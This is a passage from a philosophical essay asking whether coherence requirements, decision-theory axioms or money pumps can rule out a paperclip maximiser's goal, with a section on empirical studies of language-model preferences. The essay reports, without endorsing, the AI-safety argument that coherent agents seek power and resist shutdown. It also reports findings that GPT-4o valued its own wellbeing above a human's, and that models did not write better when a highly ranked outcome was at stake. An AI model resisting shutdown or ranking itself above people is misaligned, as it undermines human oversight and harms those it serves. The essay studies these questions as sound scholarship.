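By the same argument, she has a reason to give up her intention. She has no reason to do both, because once she does either, the reason to do the other lapses. Raz accepts that this does not show that she *ought* to make an offer, since other considerations may favour giving up the car. But the argument applies equally to the poisoner. If he has a reason to avoid incoherence, he has a reason to prepare the poison, and he has it only because he intends to kill someone. This is bootstrapping again, and Broome's *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (2005) rejects it as firmly as Raz does.

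The encyclopedia and Brunero present the argument as relying on a principle about means. On Brunero's version, if we ought to do something, we have a reason to take any step sufficient for doing it. Broome and others reject such principles, at least in their fully general form. But Raz says his version does not need one. Making an offer is one way of "giving up the intention or making an offer" rather than a means to it, just as eating an apple is one way of eating an apple or a pear.

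Raz has to reject an additional inference, from a reason to do one thing to a reason to do either that thing or something else. Otherwise, a reason to post a letter would imply a reason to post it or burn it, and by Raz's own reasoning this would imply a reason to burn it. He thinks this additional inference is unjustified anyway. A defender of the wide reading could instead keep it and deny that 3 follows from 1 and 2, on the grounds that there is a reason against the combination but not a reason for each way of avoiding it.

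If Raz is right about what follows from a reason to be coherent, such a reason would sometimes count against the maximiser's end. While the maximiser intends to make paperclips but does not intend to build its factory, it would have a reason to give up making paperclips, exactly as strong as its reason to intend to build the factory. But it would no longer have that reason to give up its end once it intended to build the factory, so the reason would not count against the end of a maximiser that was already coherent.

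Raz concludes that we should explain the car buyer's irrationality without supposing that she has a reason to be coherent. He thinks she shows a fault in her capacity to respond to the reasons she perceives, and he groups it with other faults in deliberation, such as dithering and continually changing one's mind. A coherent paperclip maximiser does not have the car buyer's fault. Raz holds that having an end generally involves believing that it is worth having, so we might criticise the maximiser for that belief. But we would then have to show that paperclips are not worth maximising.

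### Does coherence only seem to matter?

Kolodny denies that there is always a reason to be coherent, but he tries to explain why there seems to be one. On his "transparency account", coherence requires an attitude of a person when she believes that she has conclusive reason for it, so it seems to her that she has conclusive reason for every attitude that coherence requires of her. For example, a smoker who believes he has conclusive reason to quit feels pressure to intend to quit, and the pressure seems to him to come from his reasons for quitting, such as the danger to his health. He feels the same pressure even if his belief is false and he doesn't have those reasons.

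Bridges (2009) argues in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* that the account fails. One problem is that we also criticise *other* people for incoherence. The smoker's belief about his reasons may explain why he feels pressure to quit, but not why we think something is wrong with him if he resists it. The account also struggles with incoherence that does not involve beliefs about reasons. The shopper's attitudes would still clash even if she had no opinion about whether she has conclusive reason to get on her bike.

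A related theory appeals to *apparent reasons*, usually understood as the reasons a person would have if her beliefs were true. On this theory, rationality requires her to do what she would then have conclusive reason to do. This requirement applies even if she has no beliefs about reasons. But it is still hard to explain what is wrong with incoherent degrees of confidence.

On Kolodny's theory, rationality requires the maximiser to give up its end only if it believes that it has conclusive reason to. On the other theory, if the fact that a plan will kill people is a conclusive reason against it, rationality requires the maximiser to stop when it believes its plans will kill people, even if it sees nothing wrong with killing. But this requirement would not be content-neutral, because it depends on what the plans are about. According to the encyclopedia, Derek Parfit's original version of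 this second theory was arguably an account of substantive rationality.

### Worsnip on self-knowledge and deliberation

In *Fitting Things Together* (2021), Worsnip gives separate accounts of what incoherence is and why it matters. On his account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if it is part of the nature of at least some of them that anyone who holds the whole set is disposed, when fully aware of it, to revise at least one. Suppose the shopper is fully aware that she intends to shop, believes she must get on her bike now, and does not intend to get on it. If she has no tendency to change any of this, we may doubt that she really intends to shop.

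In *Review of Fitting Things Together*, Kiesewetter credits this account with explaining why we are inclined to reinterpret people who seem incoherent. It also allows for real incoherence, because people are not always fully aware of their attitudes and something may block the disposition to revise them.

Weakness of will is a difficulty for the test, because many philosophers think that a person can knowingly and stably fail to intend what she believes she ought to do. Worsnip answers that dispositions vary in strength, so weakness of will may be a milder form of incoherence. Fink (2023) objects in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* that the test also classifies innocent combinations of attitudes as incoherent. Suppose you want to go skiing but have no belief about whether you want to. If you became fully aware of the desire, you would come to believe that you had it, so your attitudes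 would change. Yet it is not irrational to want something without noticing that you want it.

Worsnip's answer is that the incoherence of a combination of attitudes is a reason to treat it as off-limits in deliberation. The shopper should not consider going shopping without her bike while believing that she needs it to get there. She can then choose among the remaining combinations on ordinary grounds, such as whether she needs food. Because coherence is not a reason for any particular attitude on this view, Worsnip avoids Kolodny's objection that we do not form beliefs and intentions for the sake of coherence. He also holds that the reason to exclude incoherent combinations is basic and does not depend on any benefit of deliberating coherently.

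Kiesewetter asks why we should accept a basic reason of this kind when we would not accept one for grammar. We often have reason to speak grammatically so that other people will understand us, but it is implausible that we always do. Worsnip could reply that it is "fitting" to exclude incoherent combinations because doing so is part of deliberating correctly. Kiesewetter compares this with the rules of a game. If you could save a life by making an incorrect move, the rules would give you no reason at all to make the correct one. If Worsnip instead uses "fitting" in a sense that implies a reason, he assumes what he needs to show. This objection seems right, but it does not undermine Worsnip's test for incoherence, which does not imply that there is a reason to be coherent.

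A coherent paperclip maximiser could examine all its attitudes and feel no tendency to revise them. On Worsnip's account, it would have reason to exclude from deliberation the combination of pursuing paperclips and not intending the necessary means, but it would have no such reason to exclude its actual plan, in which it intends those means.

### Incoherence as a guarantee of some other mistake

Kiesewetter and Errol Lord deny that we need a special reason to be coherent. On their view, a combination of attitudes is incoherent when it guarantees, whatever the person's situation, that her available reasons fail to support at least one of them. Fink sets out how this works for weakness of will. Applied to a woman who believes that she ought to exercise but does not intend to, the argument is as follows:

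1. Either she has sufficient evidence that she ought to exercise, or she does not.
2. If she does, she has decisive reason to intend to exercise, but she lacks the intention.
3. If she does not, she has decisive reason not to believe that she ought to exercise, but she has the belief.
4. So in either case she goes against a decisive reason.

At least one of her attitudes is at fault, though we may not know which. If she asks why she should change them, we can point to her reasons for exercising or to the weakness of her evidence. Incoherence still differs from an ordinary failure to respond to reasons, because the combination of attitudes is enough to guarantee that at least one of them fails to respond to her reasons.

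The main objection comes from ends that are permissible but not required. Brunero supposes that he intends to improve his department's webpage and believes that to do so he must contact technical support immediately, but does not intend to contact them. He is permitted to have this end, and good evidence supports his belief. Because improving the webpage is optional, he does not have to contact technical support either. His attitudes are incoherent together, although nothing is wrong with any of them individually.

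Kolodny and Lord both suggest that adopting an end can change one's reasons. Before Brunero decided to improve the webpage, he was free not to contact technical support, but now he ought to. This looks rather like bootstrapping, although one could limit the problem by saying that only permissible ends change one's reasons. Kiesewetter argues instead that there are reasons not to keep an intention one won't carry out, because it may lead one to waste resources. Brunero might, for example, keep an afternoon free for a job he will never do. This is plausible for most plans, but Brunero would seem just as incoherent if his intention wasted nothing.

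Degrees of confidence raise a similar problem. Suppose the evidence permits someone to be either 60 or 61 per cent confident that it will rain, and so either 40 or 39 per cent confident that it will not. If she is 61 per cent confident that it will rain and 40 per cent confident that it will not, the evidence permits each attitude, but they add up to 101 per cent. A defender of the guarantee account can deny that evidence ever leaves this much choice, or say that such evidence supports a single imprecise degree of confidence, not several precise ones.

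Worsnip adds the case of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, where the values of the options are so hard to compare that her reasons permit each preference. Kiesewetter replies that preferences usually go along with judgements about which option is better, and that reasons cannot support every judgement in the circle. If she makes no such judgements, he is willing to give up the intuition that she is irrational in exchange for a simpler, more unified theory. He notes that Worsnip makes similar sacrifices, since Worsnip's theory gives people no time to adjust incoherent attitudes before it counts them as irrational. This is a reasonable way to deal with unusual preferences, but it would be less convincing for Brunero's webpage example, since failing to intend the means to an optional end is an ordinary kind of incoherence.

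The guarantee account also has to explain many other kinds of incoherence. In *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*, Daoust (2023) finds at least 25 proposed coherence requirements in the literature and notes that Kiesewetter's book spends two chapters on four of them.

If an agent is incoherent, at least one of its attitudes lacks the support of its reasons. Coherent attitudes may lack that support too, so a coherent maximiser could still have decisive reasons to change its end. We could not discover those reasons by checking whether its attitudes fit together.

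### Attitudes that cannot all succeed

Fink proposes that attitudes are incoherent when they cannot all succeed. A belief fully succeeds only if it is true, and an intention only if the person carries it out. Suppose someone intends to recover from a trauma and intends not to smoke, but believes on good evidence that he cannot recover without smoking. Both intentions are permissible, but the three attitudes cannot all succeed, because he would then recover without smoking when that was impossible. Fink can therefore explain the clash without finding fault with any single attitude. The simplest version of his theory has more difficulty with Brunero's webpage example, because it gives success conditions only to attitudes a person has, and Brunero's problem is an intention he lacks.

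Fink also holds that an intention does not fully succeed if one ought to do the opposite. If it is a necessary truth that everyone ought to refrain from turning the world into paperclips, then the maximiser's intention could never fully succeed, and the simplest version of the theory would seem to count that intention as irrational by itself. But Fink's final version counts attitudes as irrational only if it is transparent to the agent that they cannot all succeed. A maximiser with no beliefs about what it ought to do would not meet that condition.

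## Do the axioms of decision theory exclude any goal?

The means-end and enkratic requirements each govern a few attitudes at a time. Decision theory has more demanding requirements, which apply to all of an agent's preferences together, including its preferences between gambles. If any rule of coherence excludes the goal of maximising paperclips, it might be one of these.

The best-known set comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They considered preferences between *lotteries*, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. Getting 100 paperclips for certain counts as a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1. We can also combine lotteries: pX + (1−p)Z is a lottery that leads to lottery X with probability p and otherwise to lottery Z. The axioms are as follows, for all lotteries X, Y and Z:

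1. *Completeness.* The agent likes X at least as much as Y, or likes Y at least as much as X.
2. *Transitivity.* If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. *Independence.* If it prefers X to Y, then it prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for any p between 0 and 1.
4. *Continuity.* If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both between 0 and 1, such that it prefers pX + (1−p)Z to Y, and prefers Y to qX + (1−q)Z.

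Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not reverse the preference between them. Continuity means that no lottery is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The utilities only summarise the agent's preferences. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent calculates expected utilities, or that utility is a feeling of satisfaction.

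Suppose a maximiser's utility equals the number of paperclips, and it can choose between 100 paperclips for certain and a gamble with a 20 per cent chance of 1,000 and an 80 per cent chance of none. The certain option has an expected utility of 100. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 0 = 200, so the maximiser prefers the gamble.

A more cautious maximiser might have utility equal to the square root of the number of paperclips. For this agent, the certain option is worth 10 and the gamble only about 0.2 × 31.6 = 6.3, so it takes the 100 paperclips. Both agents prefer more paperclips to fewer, and both satisfy the axioms, which don't specify how much risk to take. But the axioms link one choice to another. If we halve both probabilities, independence requires the cautious agent to prefer a 50 per cent chance of 100 paperclips to a 10 per cent chance of 1,000.

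### Why the axioms are content-neutral

Take any finite list of outcomes and give each one a utility in any way you like. Let EU(X) be the expected utility of lottery X, and imagine an agent that prefers X to Y exactly when EU(X) is greater than EU(Y). This agent satisfies all four axioms:

1. Completeness holds because, of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other.
2. Transitivity holds because "at least as large as" is itself transitive.
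3. Independence holds because EU(pX + (1−p)Z) = p·EU(X) + (1−p)·EU(Z). The two combined lotteries therefore differ in expected utility by p·(EU(X) − EU(Y)), which is positive whenever EU(X) is greater than EU(Y).
4. For continuity, suppose EU(X) > EU(Y) > EU(Z), and let r = (EU(Y) − EU(Z)) / (EU(X) − EU(Z)), which lies between 0 and 1. A lottery that gives X with probability r and otherwise Z is exactly as good as Y. So p can be any number between r and 1, and q any number between 0 and r.

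No step depends on which outcomes received the high utilities. We could have given the highest utility to the outcome with the most paperclips, to the end of malaria or to the extinction of all life.

We can reach the same conclusion without mentioning utility. Suppose a doctor's preferences satisfy the axioms and concern only how many people she cures of malaria. Replacing "people cured" with "paperclips made" throughout her preferences gives the preferences of a paperclip maximiser. In general, let π be a one-to-one relabelling of outcomes, and let πX be the lottery X with its outcomes relabelled. Suppose a second agent prefers πX to πY exactly when the doctor prefers X to Y. Relabelling a combined lottery gives the same result as combining the relabelled lotteries, so π(pX + (1−p)Z) = pπX + (1−p)πZ. The axioms involve only preferences, probabilities and combinations of lotteries, so if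 the second agent violated one of them, we could undo the relabelling and find a violation by the doctor. Since the doctor's preferences satisfy the axioms, the paperclip maximiser's do too.

The argument also covers any further axiom that mentions only these three things. Any such axiom that excluded the maximiser would also exclude the doctor. The argument takes the list of outcomes as given, and how finely to divide outcomes is a separate problem.

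### Money pumps

According to money-pump arguments, an agent should satisfy the axioms because incoherence would make it lose something it wants, which is the kind of reason Korsgaard and Bratman looked for. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates them with three cups of coffee, A, B and C, which contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. You can't taste the difference one lump makes, and you prefer less sugar when you can't taste the difference, so you prefer A to B and B to C. But you can taste the difference between one lump and three, and you have a sweet tooth, so you also prefer C to A, which makes your preferences cyclic.

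Suppose you have cup A. Someone offers to swap it for cup C, then C for cup B, and then B for A if you pay a small fee. You prefer what you are offered each time, so you accept, and you end up having paid to get back the cup you started with.

This version only works on someone who does not look ahead. If you know that all three offers are coming, you can foresee that you would accept the third. Accepting the second would therefore leave you with A minus the fee, which you like less than C, so you stop at C and pay nothing. Gustafsson replies with a different series of offers, in which accepting any offer ends the series:

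1. You can swap A for A minus a small fee.
2. If you refuse, you can swap A for B.
3. If you refuse again, you can swap A for C.

You would accept the third offer, because you prefer C to A. So the second offer is really a choice between B and C, and you would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus the fee. You prefer A to B, so if the fee is small enough, you pay it. You could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but you know you would not refuse the third. If adding a small sum to each option would not change your preferences, Gustafsson can extend the series until you pay more than a million dollars.

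Critics of the money-pump argument have long objected that an agent can keep its cyclic preferences and still avoid exploitation. Some philosophers have tried to get around these objections with a version of the argument that does not spread the trades over time, but Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that parallel objections apply to that version too. However, an agent that avoids exploiters still has cyclic preferences. The possible loss is best understood as a sign that these preferences conflict, and it would be a sign of this even if there were no exploiters.

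The agent is exploitable because of the pattern of its preferences, whatever they are about. An agent that prefers red paperclips to blue, blue to green and green to red is open to the same series of offers, and so is a philanthropist who ranks three malaria charities in a cycle. A paperclip maximiser, which simply prefers more paperclips to fewer, is not, because ranking outcomes by number cannot produce a cycle. The agent's own preferences also determine what counts as a loss. A trade that took all the maximiser's money, or killed everyone else, would be a loss to the maximiser only if it led to fewer paperclips. A money pump can therefore give the maximiser a reason to make its preferences more consistent, but only because that would get it more paperclips.

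### Must preferences be complete?

Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. The argument for completeness has been the most controversial, partly because of its role in debates about AI. Some writers on AI safety argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will avoid strategies that are worse by their own preferences, and that "coherence theorems" show that only an agent that maximises expected utility can be sure of avoiding them. They often add that such an agent is likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

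In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that no theorem shows that agents who violate the axioms are open to exploitation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not involve exploitation. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse by the agent's own preferences, but it assumes that those preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

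Thornley argues that an agent can prefer neither of two things without being indifferent between them, so completeness need not hold. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will make you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg might not make you prefer the egg. If it doesn't, you have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness forbids.

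The money pump for completeness is meant to exploit the gap. You start with the egg. You are willing to swap it for the album, since you don't prefer the egg, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, since you don't prefer the album. If you make both swaps, you lose a dollar. But Thornley points out that your preferences don't force you to make either swap. You could follow a policy of never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. After giving up the egg, you would refuse the egg minus a dollar. Thornley argues that if your strict preferences are transitive, and you know what trades are coming and can plan ahead, this policy protects you from every money pump for completeness and never requires you to act against your preferences.

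One reply is that following the policy amounts to changing your preferences, because you now behave as if you preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. This seems wrong, since the policy applies only if you have already turned down the egg. If you had never owned the egg, you could still choose either. A better objection is that your choice now depends on options you can no longer have. Gustafsson assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options the agent still has, and he rejects the idea that an agent can escape money pumps by resolutely sticking to a plan. A more conciliatory reply is that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences may behave as if it had picked one utility function at random at the start and followed it from then on, so a weaker coherence theorem might be true.

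Thornley seems right that a preferential gap does not by itself force an agent into a loss. But the dispute over completeness makes no difference to whether the axioms exclude the maximiser's goal. If completeness is a requirement, an agent with a gap between paperclips and staples has to close it, but may prefer either. If completeness is not a requirement, every set of preferences that satisfies the four axioms is still coherent, and so are some incomplete ones.

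### Goals without a ceiling

The proof of content neutrality assumed a finite list of outcomes, but the number of paperclips has no upper limit. The result still holds if each lottery has finitely many possible prizes, because every expected utility is then a finite sum, but problems arise when a lottery has infinitely many.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and then pays out 2ⁿ paperclips, where n is the number of tosses. The chance of getting 2ⁿ paperclips is 1/2ⁿ. If utility equals the number of paperclips, the expected utility of this gamble is

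(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. This is a version of the St Petersburg gamble. The maximiser would give up any finite number of paperclips for a ticket, even though seven tickets in eight pay eight paperclips or fewer.

An agent with these preferences violates continuity. It prefers the gamble to 100 paperclips, and 100 paperclips to none, so continuity implies that it will prefer the 100 paperclips to a small enough chance of the gamble. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the gamble has infinite expected utility, so the agent will prefer any chance of it to the 100 paperclips.

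*Unbounded utility functions and precommitment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such agents are also open to money pumps. Suppose the maximiser has one ticket and can later buy another for its winnings plus one paperclip. Whatever the first ticket pays will be finite, so the maximiser will prefer to buy the second. It can foresee this before the first toss. The trade leaves it with a gamble just like the one it started with, except that every prize is one paperclip smaller.

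These gambles also cause difficulties for other theories of coherence. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show that, in a theory based on the work of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, coherence can prevent an agent from being indifferent between two such gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory avoids the problem by excluding such utilities. Savage derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, and his axioms imply that utility is *bounded*, meaning that it has an upper and a lower limit. It would not be enough for each extra paperclip to matter less than the one before. If utility equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of paperclips, it rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. We can then recreate the problem by increasing the prizes to 2^(2ⁿ) paperclips, which have a utility of 2ⁿ.

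So Savage's axioms exclude the goal of maximising the expected number of paperclips where that number has no limit. But an agent can satisfy the axioms and still always prefer more paperclips to fewer. Suppose that the utility of n paperclips is n/(n + 1,000), which rises with every extra paperclip but never reaches 1. The agent still prefers a 20 per cent chance of 1,000 paperclips, which has an expected utility of 0.1, to 100 paperclips for certain, which have a utility of about 0.09. But the St Petersburg gamble now has an expected utility of only about 0.0095, so the agent would rather have ten paperclips, which have a utility of about 0.0099.

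The bounded agent behaves differently when a lot is at stake. If it has a million paperclips, their utility is about 0.999, and it will not risk them on a coin toss for any prize. However, it would still turn the world into paperclips if it could do so safely. The restriction also applies regardless of what the agent values. A doctor who valued every cure equally, with no upper limit, would violate Savage's axioms in the same way, and could satisfy them by adopting the same kind of bounded utility function.

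Even this restriction is optional, because weaker axioms permit unbounded utility. Fishburn (1975), in *Unbounded Expected Utility*, considers only lotteries with finite expected utility, which excludes the St Petersburg gamble. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* extends Savage's theory with a condition called truncation-continuity, and *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* drops completeness. If Thornley is right about completeness, the last approach has some independent appeal.

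### Coherence and content in language models

Researchers have also tried to measure whether real AI systems have coherent preferences, and what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and put the outcomes in both orders.

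Mazeika and colleagues then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, they gave each outcome an average utility and an amount of random variation. The further apart two averages were, relative to the variation, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher average. These utilities predicted the answers of larger models better. The chance that preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes than those of smaller models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

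Some of these preferences were disturbing. According to Mazeika and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They also trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to give the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, while how often it chose its highest-utility option fell from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect from content neutrality, since the training changed much of what the model preferred but did little damage to the structure of its choices.

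A model that must answer "A" or "B" has no direct way to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that models sometimes chose "A" whichever outcome came first. They interpreted this as indifference, and found that the utilities fit better when they averaged over the two orders. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested the method by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "no preference" for every pair. They did not calculate exchange rates, as Mazeika and colleagues did, but their result makes it hard to treat the ranking of nationalities as a settled preference.

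In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. "Depends" might reflect a preferential gap, which forced choices cannot distinguish from indifference. Mazeika and colleagues took a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences were complete, but some of that decisiveness may have come from the question's format.

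One way to detect a gap is to improve one of the options slightly, as in Thornley's example of the egg. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a related test on newer models. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and had the models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one when the alternative is the same. On average, the models met this standard in only 59.5 per cent of cases, although they picked the better version 97.3 per cent of the time when comparing two versions directly.

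This test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. The models' choices did mostly move in the right direction. But Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with model size. With reasoning switched off, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent. Letting the models reason before answering raised these scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

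Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that some incoherence arises because a model contains several rankings. They asked seven models, among other things, whom a runaway car should hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A group of voters can produce such a cycle even if each voter is consistent. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random variation around a single ranking could not explain the models' inconsistencies, and for many combinations of model and task, a mixture of rankings predicted the answers better than one ranking did. If a model is such a mixture, each of its rankings may satisfy the axioms, and the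 model violates them only if we treat it as a single agent.

These results do not flatly contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small models and used a stricter standard, which requires a model that usually chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, also found large inconsistencies in six models, but they asked the models to estimate what a *person* would pay for things like flights and hotels, so their results are weaker evidence about the models' own preferences.

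Even a coherent ranking may not show that a model aims at the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, again found coherent rankings in seven models, with fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their writing won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers urged the models to do well, the judges preferred that work 76.8 per cent of the time. The models could evidently write better, but they did not do so when offered an outcome they ranked highly.

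## Can coherence be judged without judging which differences matter?

The proof that the axioms exclude no goal took the list of outcomes as given. John Broome argues that we cannot draw up that list without judging what it is rational to care about. If he is right, anyone who accepts coherence requirements must also accept some limits on what an agent may prefer, and those limits might exclude the maximiser's end.

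Broome argues against a form of the Humean view that no final end is irrational in itself. The view is named after David Hume, who wrote that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome states the view in terms of preferences and distinguishes two versions. An *extreme Humean* thinks that no preferences are irrational, singly or together. A *moderate Humean* agrees that no preference is irrational on its own, but thinks that some patterns of preferences are. She would not criticise a man just for preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger, but she would if he also preferred the scratched finger to a headache and the headache to the end of the world.

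The moderate Humean accepts two kinds of constraint. The first connects means with ends. If you care about actions A and B only for their results, and you prefer A's result, it is irrational to prefer B. The second is consistency, which includes transitivity and the other axioms of decision theory. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) describes standard decision theory as a formal version of moderate Humeanism, so Broome's argument also challenges the usual understanding of the axioms.

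### Maurice's holidays

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone to the mountains. (Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured, not cowardly.) Writing ≻ for "is preferred to", his preferences are

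home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home

which is a cycle. Transitivity seems to condemn him, although his explanation makes sense.

Maurice can answer that we have described his options badly. Staying at home after turning down mountaineering is one outcome, and staying at home without having turned it down is another. He likes the cowardly version least and the other version best:

home (mountaineering not turned down) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (mountaineering turned down)

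This ranking has no cycle.

Dividing an outcome like this is plainly right in some cases. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) adapts an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a host offers a dinner guest a choice of two desserts and will eat the other one herself. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, he politely takes the small one. Nobody would call him incoherent, because taking the big apple and leaving the host an orange is different from taking it and leaving her a small apple.

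### Removing any cycle

But the same device also works for people with much worse reasons. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He has the last preference because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen. If we divide "Fiat" into separate options according to which shares he turned down, Herb's cycle disappears too.

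We can do this for any preferences between pairs of options. We describe each outcome as getting one option *having turned down* another. If the agent prefers X to Y, we give "X, having turned down Y" a utility of 1 and "Y, having turned down X" a utility of 0. If it is indifferent, we give both a utility of ½. Maurice's utilities are then as follows.

| Choice | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
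| Home or Rome | Home, having turned down Rome | Rome, having turned down home |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, having turned down mountaineering | Mountaineering, having turned down Rome |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering, having turned down home | Home, having turned down mountaineering |

Each outcome belongs to only one choice, so we never have to give it two different utilities. A ranking by utility is always complete and transitive. So whatever an agent prefers, there is some description of its options on which its preferences satisfy both axioms. If we accept every description, no preferences can violate transitivity. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

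Other axioms face the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a case from the economist Allais. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options differs from the first only in that a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 has been replaced with a 66 per cent chance of nothing in both, so these preferences violate the independence axiom. But winning nothing may feel worse to someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. If we count "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome, the violation disappears.

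The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on how we interpret outcomes, decision theory becomes empty (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin 2021, *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*).

### Broome's requirements of indifference

Broome thinks we can avoid emptiness only by ruling that some differences between outcomes do not matter. He offers two ways to do this, which he regards as equivalent. We can count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we can divide outcomes as finely as we like, but say that rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them unless they differ in such a way. Broome calls rules of the second kind *rational requirements of indifference*, and he calls a difference that makes a preference rational a *justifier*.

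Suppose that rationality requires Herb to be indifferent between buying Fiat having turned down Renault and buying Fiat having turned down Volkswagen. His divided preferences are

Fiat (Renault turned down) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat (Volkswagen turned down)

If Herb must rank the two Fiat outcomes equally, he violates transitivity by putting one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen. So transitivity is grounds for calling Herb irrational only when combined with the requirement of indifference.

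A moderate Humean cannot accept this requirement, because she holds that no preference is irrational on its own, and the requirement forbids Herb to prefer one Fiat outcome to the other however well that preference fits with his other preferences. But if she rejects all such requirements, she cannot object to any pattern of preferences between real options. Broome concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

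The argument also casts doubt on one mark of structural rationality. We could call Ravi's beliefs about taxes incoherent without any view about taxes, but if Broome is right, we cannot call Herb's preferences incoherent until we decide whether it is rational to care about which shares one turned down.

Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" is ambiguous here. In a thin sense, a preference is rational if it coheres with one's other attitudes, while in a thick sense it must also be justifiable. Broome needs the thick sense, because Herb's preference between the two Fiat outcomes coheres with everything else he wants. A requirement of indifference is therefore substantive, and the argument implies that we need some substantive rationality before we can apply a structural requirement.

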